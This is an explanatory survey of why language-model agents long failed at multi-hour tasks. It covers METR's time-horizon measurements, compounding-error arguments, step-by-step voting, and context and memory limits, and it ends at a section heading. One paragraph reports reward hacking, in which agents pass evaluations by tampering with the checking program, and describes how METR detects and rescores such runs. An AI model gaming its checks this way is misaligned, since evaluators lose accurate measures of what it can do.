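# Why language models lagged at long autonomous tasks: the competing explanations

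## How far language models lagged on long tasks, and how the lag is measured

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training it can answer questions, write code and solve mathematics problems. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In principle an agent can do work that takes a person hours or days, such as repairing a piece of software or running an experiment. For several years agents mostly failed at such work, although the models inside them had long been able to answer expert questions. Researchers still disagree about why the agents failed.

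In early 2025, the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The models almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but succeeded less than one time in ten on tasks that take a person more than about four hours. METR thought agents lacked the ability to string many actions together more than they lacked the knowledge for any single action.

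Some direct evidence supports that reading. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read the records of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI thinking model (one trained to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts). In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 more it gave up too early; only 6 came from faulty reasoning or arithmetic. o1 repeated itself in only 2 of its 32 failures but gave up too early in 16. The samples are small and o1's failures come from harder tasks, so the two models' figures are hard to compare. For both models, though, most failures came from repeating a failed action or giving up too early.

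### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, a company's web shop handles dates with a library, a package of ready-made code from outside the company. A new version of the library renames several functions and, less noticeably, returns times in universal time instead of local time. The company asks a coding agent to upgrade the library across its repository, the folder that holds all of the shop's code. About 40 files use the old functions.

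The job takes the agent about 100 steps, where a step is one action and its result. In steps 1 to 11 it reads the release notes and searches for every use of the library. At step 12 it discovers that invoices must keep showing local time because the tax authority requires it, and decides to add a conversion there. It then edits the files one after another, testing as it goes. At step 70 it reaches the file that prints the invoices, where it needs the decision from step 12. From step 86 on it runs all the tests together, traces the failures and fixes them, and at step 100 it reports that the upgrade is complete. The full record of these steps is called the agent's trajectory.

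The model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them, returns the output and manages what the model sees at each step. The model can see only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and this limit is called the context window. Suppose each step adds 3,000 tokens of commands, code and test output. A 200,000-token window then fills at about step 67, and the harness has to remove something before the agent gets to the invoices. One common remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the trajectory with a summary. If the summary omits the tax rule, the agent may break the invoices even though it follows its instructions.

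### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A long horizon is a property of the task, which needs many dependent steps. A long context is a property of the model, which can take in a lot of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which keeps information after it has left the context window or the session has ended.

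Any of these can occur without the others. With good compaction, a harness can let a model complete the library upgrade with a short context window. A model that reads a 500-page contract to answer one question needs a long context but only one step. An assistant that remembers its user's favourite airline from month to month has long-term memory but may never be given a long task. The distinction matters in practice because a larger context window doesn't help an agent that gives up early, and a store of old conversations does little for one that misread the release notes at step 3.

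Chen and colleagues measure the length of a task in steps. METR measures it in the working time of a skilled person, and requires that the work be hard to divide among many people. On its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Searching an enormous document for a single sentence fails the condition for the same reason. METR's typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The library upgrade falls in between, because a team could divide most of the files, but the person working on the invoices would need to know about the tax rule.

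### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks that a computer can score. The tasks take from one second to 30 hours, and almost all are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

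Next, people are timed doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals with around five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings. Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance.

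The third stage fits a curve to these results for each agent:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, with natural logarithms, the curve predicts success on two thirds of half-hour tasks, one third of two-hour tasks and one ninth of eight-hour tasks. A β at or slightly below 1 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

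In the final stage, Kwa and colleagues plot each model's h on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. The estimate is 207 days for 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a selection that happens to be easy or hard shifts every model's estimate in the same direction but has little effect on the trend.

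A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, not each task. METR's example is GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day.

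### The series from 2019 to 2026

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of models from GPT-4 onwards (METR, 2026). The later entries in the table come from METR's running page and from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues, original tasks |
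| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra, after the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR, at the limit of the tasks |

The lag was large and then shrank quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 could discuss law and medicine at a professional level, but its horizon on software tasks was only minutes long. Three years later, the best horizon was at least 270 times longer. METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, with the old estimates kept for the three oldest models, and every 89 days when counting only models since 2024.

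These figures are not all on the same scale. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, although the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less (METR, 2026). Because the January figures predate it, GPT-5's 214 minutes may be somewhat too high compared with the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, and a doubling time based on the January figures may be somewhat too short. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the rise from minutes to hours.

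Estimates are less reliable at the top of the range. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which it often fails, and by 2026 few remained. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the larger set was close to saturation. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are the most likely to be guesses. Because so little data constrains the long end of the curve, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

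Cheating makes this worse, because an agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the result. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers then examine and rescore where necessary. When only a handful of long tasks separate a 10-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, a few of these decisions can change the estimate a lot. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how such runs were treated, and METR did not consider the estimate robust.

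*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, updates the earlier measurements. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long tasks, so the one-week figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged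 none of the results useful.

Models do less well on work outside the benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' unaided success rates on the company's own research tasks. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. By those figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, compared with about a week in METR's measurements.

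Part of that difference probably arises because the estimates count different people's hours. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, two to four of their hours could equal 10 to 72 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes a working week. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is too wide for this explanation. He estimates it at 33 times for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times for Google's, at 80% success. His comparison relies on horizons extrapolated from a general capability index, which makes it less certain. But METR's own work points in the same direction. Agents do worse on messier tasks of equal length, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work and not just its automatic score.

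### Explanations in training and explanations at run time

None of these measurements shows why length should be a problem. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a METR researcher, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The first concerns how the model was trained. Developers probably used many short tasks and few long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed amount of computing power covers more of them. The second concerns what goes wrong while the agent works, whatever its training. Both can be true at once. If an agent loses the tax rule by step 70, the immediate cause is something in its context at that moment, and it may handle that situation badly because it never met one like it in training.

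Three of the usual explanations concern what happens while the agent is running. First, each step has some chance of going wrong (the per-step error rate), and over 100 dependent steps even a small chance can make failure likely. Second, the context window is limited and the agent may have no long-term memory, so it loses decisions that it still needs. Third, agents are weak at noticing and repairing their own mistakes during a task (self-correction), and a mistake that stays in the context can make further mistakes more likely (self-conditioning).

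Two further explanations concern training. One is that models have seen too few long trajectories to learn what competent work over many hours looks like. The other is the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that earn reward. A long task often brings a single reward for the outcome at the end, so if the library upgrade fails, the reward doesn't show which of the 100 steps was to blame.

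The rival view is that long tasks pose different kinds of difficulty from short ones. An eight-hour job may require design taste, specialised knowledge or good time management, which a five-minute job doesn't test and which an agent could lack even if it made no slips and forgot nothing. Three of the METR researcher's five hypotheses fit this view, and the other two concern errors that build up from step to step. The researcher doubts that missing expertise explains much on METR's own tasks, where models seem to know the relevant fields well, but also suspects that the simple version of the error explanation, a constant hazard rate, is wrong. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given success so far, and when researchers fit it to agents' runs, it falls as the task goes on. METR's choice of tasks may favour the view that long tasks pose different kinds of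 difficulty, because METR left out work that is long only through repetition, and its long tasks may therefore demand more specialised knowledge than its short ones.

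## Errors that multiply with every step

The simplest explanation of the lag is that errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing all n steps is then p^n. The library upgrade takes 100 steps, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes the upgrade only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 95% about once in 170 attempts.

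To find how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

For small error rates, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

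This would explain why models pass exams but fail at projects. Exam questions are separate, so a model that answers 99 out of 100 correctly scores 99%. An agent that gets 99 out of 100 dependent steps right may still fail the whole task, for example by leaving the shop with invoices that show the wrong time.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, made the best-known version of the argument at a debate in New York in March 2023. He was criticizing autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, each depending on those before it. All possible texts form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers occupy a small part of it. If each token has probability e of leaving the correct part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

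LeCun allowed that training can reduce e. But in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training cannot remove the problem, because the model still produces one token after another and the errors still accumulate. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive models "doomed" and the fault "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposes a system that would first search for an answer that best meets an objective and only then put it into words. He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

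The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before, and that an answer never returns to the correct part of the tree once it has left. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the first premise, independence, "a very strong assumption", but he still held that the drift is exponential.

Critics mostly attacked the premise that a model cannot recover from an error. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. The chance of error then rises and later falls as the text grows, which (1 − e)^n does not allow. Another commenter objected to the assumption that errors are independent, because a model that has begun a sentence or a line of thought is strongly constrained to continue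 it consistently.

LeCun's defenders in the same discussion had a better argument than the formula. A model learns from text written by people, which rarely contains a model's peculiar mistakes followed by corrections. Once the model has made such a mistake, it has to continue a text unlike those it learned from, so another mistake becomes more likely. One defender tested GPT-4 at chess by asking it to propose three legal moves each turn, choose one and check in writing that it was legal. It played sensibly for about 25 moves, then proposed three illegal ones and approved one of them when it checked. But within days the same commenter had become less convinced that the models were doomed, and thought that some abilities, such as grammar, might never break down, however long the text.

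Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but proposes testing the premises. His alternative model has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent on track goes wrong with probability e, and an agent off track recovers with probability r. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that chance is 91% at both step 100 and step 10,000. Without recovery, it is 37% at step 100. Miranda suggests fitting both models to real records of success at different task lengths, especially for agents that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output, such as a proof checker. A software project's tests do a similar job for a coding agent.

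The two-state model overestimates how often agents succeed in one respect, because it treats every mistake as reversible. If the web shop has already sent customers invoices with the wrong times, no later step can unsend them. A fairer version of the original argument would count only the errors that the agent fails to repair. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do harm. Its rate of unrepaired errors is then 0.1% per step, and it completes the 100-step upgrade about 90% of the time. Repairing nine in ten errors helps as much as making one-tenth as many, so the argument about compounding errors depends heavily on how well agents correct themselves.

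### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The same formula can also support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive it as Proposition 1 from the two premises they take from LeCun, then examine what happens as p rises. An improvement from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time, from 34 steps to 69, even though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions. Another half a percentage point doubles the length again, to 138 steps.

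They also work out what accuracy an agent needs for its 50% length to keep doubling at a steady rate, as METR found that it did. Starting from a length of one step, after t doublings the required accuracy is

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

which gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% for lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps. Each doubling requires a smaller gain than the one before. Someone who watched only the accuracy on single steps would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while the tasks that agents could complete were growing as fast as ever.

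LeCun and Sinha's group agree on the mathematics. At any fixed error rate, an agent will fail if the task is long enough, as LeCun argued. But tasks have a finite length, so what matters in practice is whether error rates fall as fast as people want tasks to lengthen. METR's data suggest that for some years they did. If failure accumulates at a steady rate, the rise in horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 means that the failure rate per minute of human work fell about 200-fold in three years. The formula is compatible with that fall but does not explain it. Sinha and colleagues do not treat their proposition as a description of real models, and in their experiments accuracy per step declined as the task went on.

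### An agent's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the argument over to METR's time horizons by borrowing from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its simplest model is a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms behave like this, which is why a radioactive material has a half-life. If agents do too, an agent with half-life h succeeds on a task that takes people time t with probability

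p(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

and its 50% time horizon is simply its half-life.

In Ord's model, a 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row, all of which must succeed, even if the task doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

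The half-life determines the whole curve, which gives Ord a prediction to check. The task length that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first set of results, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord regards as within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, better for some models and worse for others. Since his curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two, he considers it the more likely explanation. He did not run a formal comparison and asked for someone to do so.

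The prediction looks weaker across several models. The ratio ranges from 0.17 to 0.25 among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.25, is closest to Ord's figure of 0.322. If noise were the only cause of the gap, some models should have come out above 0.322. Low ratios mean that agents fail more on short tasks, and less on long ones, than a constant hazard rate implies. This agrees with later fits to agents' runs, which found a falling hazard rate.

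If the model holds even roughly, agents can reliably do only tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. Ord puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that means about nine minutes at 90% and less than a minute at 99%. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would do tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first did them half the time. At the 89-day doubling time METR measured for models since 2024, the gap would be about a year and a half.

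If a task were a long chain of parts that all had to succeed, one would expect a constant hazard rate, so Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Human results seem at first to support the comparison. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%, perhaps because they are better at repairing earlier mistakes.

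Ord himself offers a less interesting explanation. METR's human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the weaker ones would drop out early and the stronger ones would account for most successes on long tasks, so the combined curve would decline more slowly than any single person's. The same can happen with agents if some tasks are easier than others for their length. A smooth curve for a whole set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside any one attempt.

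Repeated attempts at the same task also give reason to doubt that independent, random slips cause most failures. In METR's GPT-5 example, the attempts usually all succeeded or all failed. If the model had an even chance of success on every attempt, eight attempts would all end the same way less than 1% of the time. So at least part of what looks like a steady risk of error comes from mixing tasks the agent can do with tasks it cannot.

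One of Ord's observations holds even if the hazard rate is not constant. In the web version of his paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), he notes that dividing the hazard rate by the same number at every point in a task multiplies the horizon at every success rate by that number, and that nothing else does so. METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost identical rates, every 212 and 213 days. New generations of models therefore seem to have reduced the risk of failure by the same proportion throughout the task, with no special gain at the difficult end.

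### Splitting a task and voting on every step

If compounding errors are the obstacle, developers can either train a model that makes fewer errors or catch each error before the next step builds on it. A commenter on the forum post against LeCun suggested a version of the second approach, which was to have a model write only short answers, use a model to check them, and feed them into the next request. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the second approach to a task of a million steps.

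One test of how errors accumulate used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero.

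Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per call. Each call gave it the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement. The next call included that move and arrangement but no earlier history. Splitting the task this way allows the system to ask the model the same small question several times and take a vote. Without the vote, the split would not help, because a million calls offer a million chances to go wrong.

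The voting rule accepts the first answer that leads every rival by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its errors go to a single wrong answer (the worst case for a vote), the chance that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in 10,000, and a lead of three cuts it to about one in a million. Over 100 steps, a lead of two raises the chance of complete success from 37% to 99%. Over the million moves of the puzzle, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with ten times as many steps needs about ten times as many model calls, plus slightly more for the extra votes.

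The saving depends on voting after every step. If each call has to produce many steps before a vote, it is less likely to get them all right, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% accuracy per move, letting each call make 100 moves multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and letting it make 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000. This may be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal improvements when they let models carry out many steps in a single turn and then took a majority vote.

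Voting also relies on the errors being independent, an assumption LeCun called strong. If the model tends to make the same mistake whenever it meets a certain arrangement of disks, more votes only confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were hard to settle, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, they discarded any response that ran beyond 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, against roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones, and they often showed the model reasoning in circles.

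With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that does no extended reasoning. The thinking model o3-mini had a lower error rate, but the saving on each call was worth more than the extra accuracy. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which suggests that a long task does not make its individual steps less reliable when each one starts from a clean state.

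So some long tasks can be completed despite compounding errors, but this puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They knew in advance what counted as a step. Each step had one correct answer, so the system could compare votes by exact match. A short description of the disks also contained everything the model needed to know about earlier steps. Meyerson and colleagues call this kind of work execution. They distinguish it from insight, which is finding a plan, and leave insight mostly to future research. In early experiments, they had models split problems into parts themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They consider it an open question which important tasks are hard to split this way.

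The method also needs a model that gets each step right more often than not, because voting makes the results worse on steps the model usually gets wrong. If only 40% of its answers are correct and the rest agree on the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of success to 23%. One weak step can account for almost all of the risk. An agent that is 99.9% reliable on 99 steps and 50% reliable on one completes the whole task 45% of the time.

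The library upgrade has both kinds of step. Renaming a function in one of the 40 files suits splitting and voting, since the change is small, the right answer is nearly always the same, and the tests can confirm it. Splitting and voting don't suit step 12, where the agent has to notice the tax rule and see that it affects the invoices. If most calls overlook the rule, the winning answer will leave it out. Even if the system gets step 12 right, the call that edits the invoices at step 70 starts afresh, so it will have the rule only if someone decided in advance to include it in the description passed from one step to the next.

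## Limited context and memory

In the library upgrade, the agent finds the tax rule at step 12 and needs it at step 70. Three things can go wrong in between. The text may no longer fit in the context window, so the harness removes the rule. The rule may still be in the window, but the model overlooks it among the other text. Or the session may end at step 50, and the next one starts without the rule. Chen and colleagues similarly sort the research on long tasks by whether a system carries the work within one context, across several contexts joined by a harness, or across separate sessions.

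Many developers regard context as the main obstacle to long tasks. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Cloud AI, calls context management "the central bottleneck". The evidence for that claim differs a good deal across the three failures.

### How quickly a window fills

The upgrade produces 300,000 tokens, too many for the 200,000-token window. If the harness trimmed the test output so that each step added only 2,000 tokens, the upgrade would just fit. A million-token window would hold the untrimmed upgrade three times over, but not a job ten times as long.

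The model reads far more than the job produces, because the harness normally sends it the whole history again at every step. After n steps of s tokens each, the total reading comes to

s × n(n + 1) / 2

which for 100 steps of 3,000 tokens is about 15 million tokens, 50 times the length of the trajectory. Twice as many steps means four times as much reading.

Agents reread their context at each model call, which is why runs of several hours use tens of millions of tokens. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which agents run a simulated business, a typical run lasted five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens, although the agent never saw more than the latest 30,000 at once. Each run allowed 2,000 messages, about half of them from the model, and a thousand calls of 30,000 tokens each would total 30 million. Most of the 25 million tokens were therefore text the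 model was rereading.

### Text that fits but is used badly

A model can miss information that is in its context. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested this with agents that click and type on live websites. They split each of 56 tasks that an agent running on Claude had already completed into two parts, the second of which made no sense without the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near a certain airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The agent then started the second part on whatever page the last unrelated task had ended on.

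With no history inserted, GPT-4.1 completed 44% of the tasks and o4-mini 46%. With 150,000 tokens of history inserted, GPT-4.1 completed 2.7% and o4-mini 21%. Chung and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 40–50% to under 10%, but that summary doesn't fit o4-mini, the only model in the test that reasoned at length before acting.

Many agents continued with the wrong task. An agent asked for an amusement park's map might keep looking for restaurants because the last inserted task had been about restaurants. Another returned to the right cruise company's site but lost the detail that the user wanted a trip from Miami to the Bahamas, so it ran a general search and stopped. 44% of GPT-4.1's attempts ended in a loop, and agents seldom escaped from loops even though their instructions told them how to.

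*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, attributes the drop mainly to loops and lost objectives rather than failed retrieval. But in Chung and colleagues' own counts, which treated retrieval as successful if the agent got back to the right website, retrieval failed in 72% of GPT-4.1's attempts, 48% of Claude 3.7's and 41% of o4-mini's. Failed retrieval accounted for more than half of all failures for each of these models and slightly under half for the fourth, Llama 4.

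However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Success fell by about 30% once the researchers inserted unrelated history, and the mix of failures showed no clear trend as the history grew. Part of the loss probably came from the interruption, since the agent had to return to an old task from the wrong website. A coding agent's history consists mostly of its own task, so length alone may harm it less. But that history also contains the agent's own mistakes. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of such mistakes from the effect of length.

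It also matters whether an agent fails by not finishing or by finishing with a wrong answer. In *AgentSwing* (2026), a paper on web agents, the researchers write the success rate as a product:

success = η × ρ

Here η is the chance that the agent reaches an answer before it runs out of context or turns, and ρ is the chance that the answer is right. An agent that finishes half its tasks and gets 80% of those right scores 40%, the same as one that finishes 80% and gets half of those right, but more context or turns would mainly help the agent that finishes less often. In Chung and colleagues' data, o4-mini finished 37% of its attempts and got 93% of those right. Claude 3.7 finished 47% but got only 65% of those right, so it also tended to stop too early.

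Albayaydh and colleagues summarise a study that found a similar decline in coding agents. As conversations grew longer, the agents reread files they had already dealt with, repeated tool calls that had failed and wrote redundant summaries, which took up still more of the context.

### Compaction, notes and sub-agents

Compaction lets an agent keep working when the full text of a task won't fit in its context window. The harness tracks how full the window is. At, say, 180,000 tokens, which the upgrade reaches at step 60, the harness prompts the model to summarise the goal, the decisions made, the files finished and the tests still failing. It then starts a fresh context with the original instructions and the summary, perhaps 5,000 tokens in all, and the agent continues from step 61. The remaining 40 steps add 120,000 tokens, which fit easily in the new context.

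The weakness of summarising is that the model has to guess at step 60 what it will need at step 70. In a very long run, it also has to summarise its earlier summaries. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, ten in a row keep it only about 60% of the time.

An agent can avoid this repeated copying by writing notes to a file. If it records the tax rule at step 12, the wording stays the same however often the harness compacts the context, and the agent can reread it before editing the invoices. This works only if the agent judges at step 12 that the rule is worth writing down and looks at the file at step 70. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business in its notes but never reread any of them. They thought the writing itself might still have helped it reason.

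Sub-agents keep the detail out of the main context in the first place. A lead agent gives each file to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context, does the work and returns a short report. If reading, editing and testing a file takes 6,000 tokens and the report takes 200, the lead agent's context grows by 8,000 tokens over 40 files instead of 240,000. The lead agent still has to tell the sub-agent editing the invoices about the tax rule. In Context-Folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues describe, a single agent similarly branches off to complete a sub-task, then collapses the branch into a summary.

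COMPASS combines these ideas using three agents. One does the work. A second watches it for loops, misused tools and signs that the job is done, and interrupts when it finds one. A third keeps structured notes on what has worked, what has failed and what remains uncertain, and after each interruption writes the first agent a short new brief. Wan and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers require piecing together facts from many web pages.

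| Gemini 2.5 Pro with | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| search and browsing only | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| plus a tool for reflecting on its progress | 26.4% | 20.6% |
| plus a tool for managing its context | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| COMPASS, with separate agents for each role | 35.4% | 31.7% |

On BrowseComp, reflection added nearly ten points and context management a little over three. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard expert questions, context management added more. The researchers added the tools in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much context management would have added alone, but limited context looks more like one bottleneck among several than the central one. OpenAI's DeepResearch, an agent built on a different model, o3, scored 51.1% on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues consider it unresolved how much long-task ability comes from the model and how much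 from the harness.

Better access to the right text doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. In tests at 150,000 tokens, Chung and colleagues had the model summarize the parts of its history relevant to the current sub-task before each action. The gains were modest, and in a few cases the agent continued with the unrelated task even though the summary was relevant.

### Training models to manage their own context

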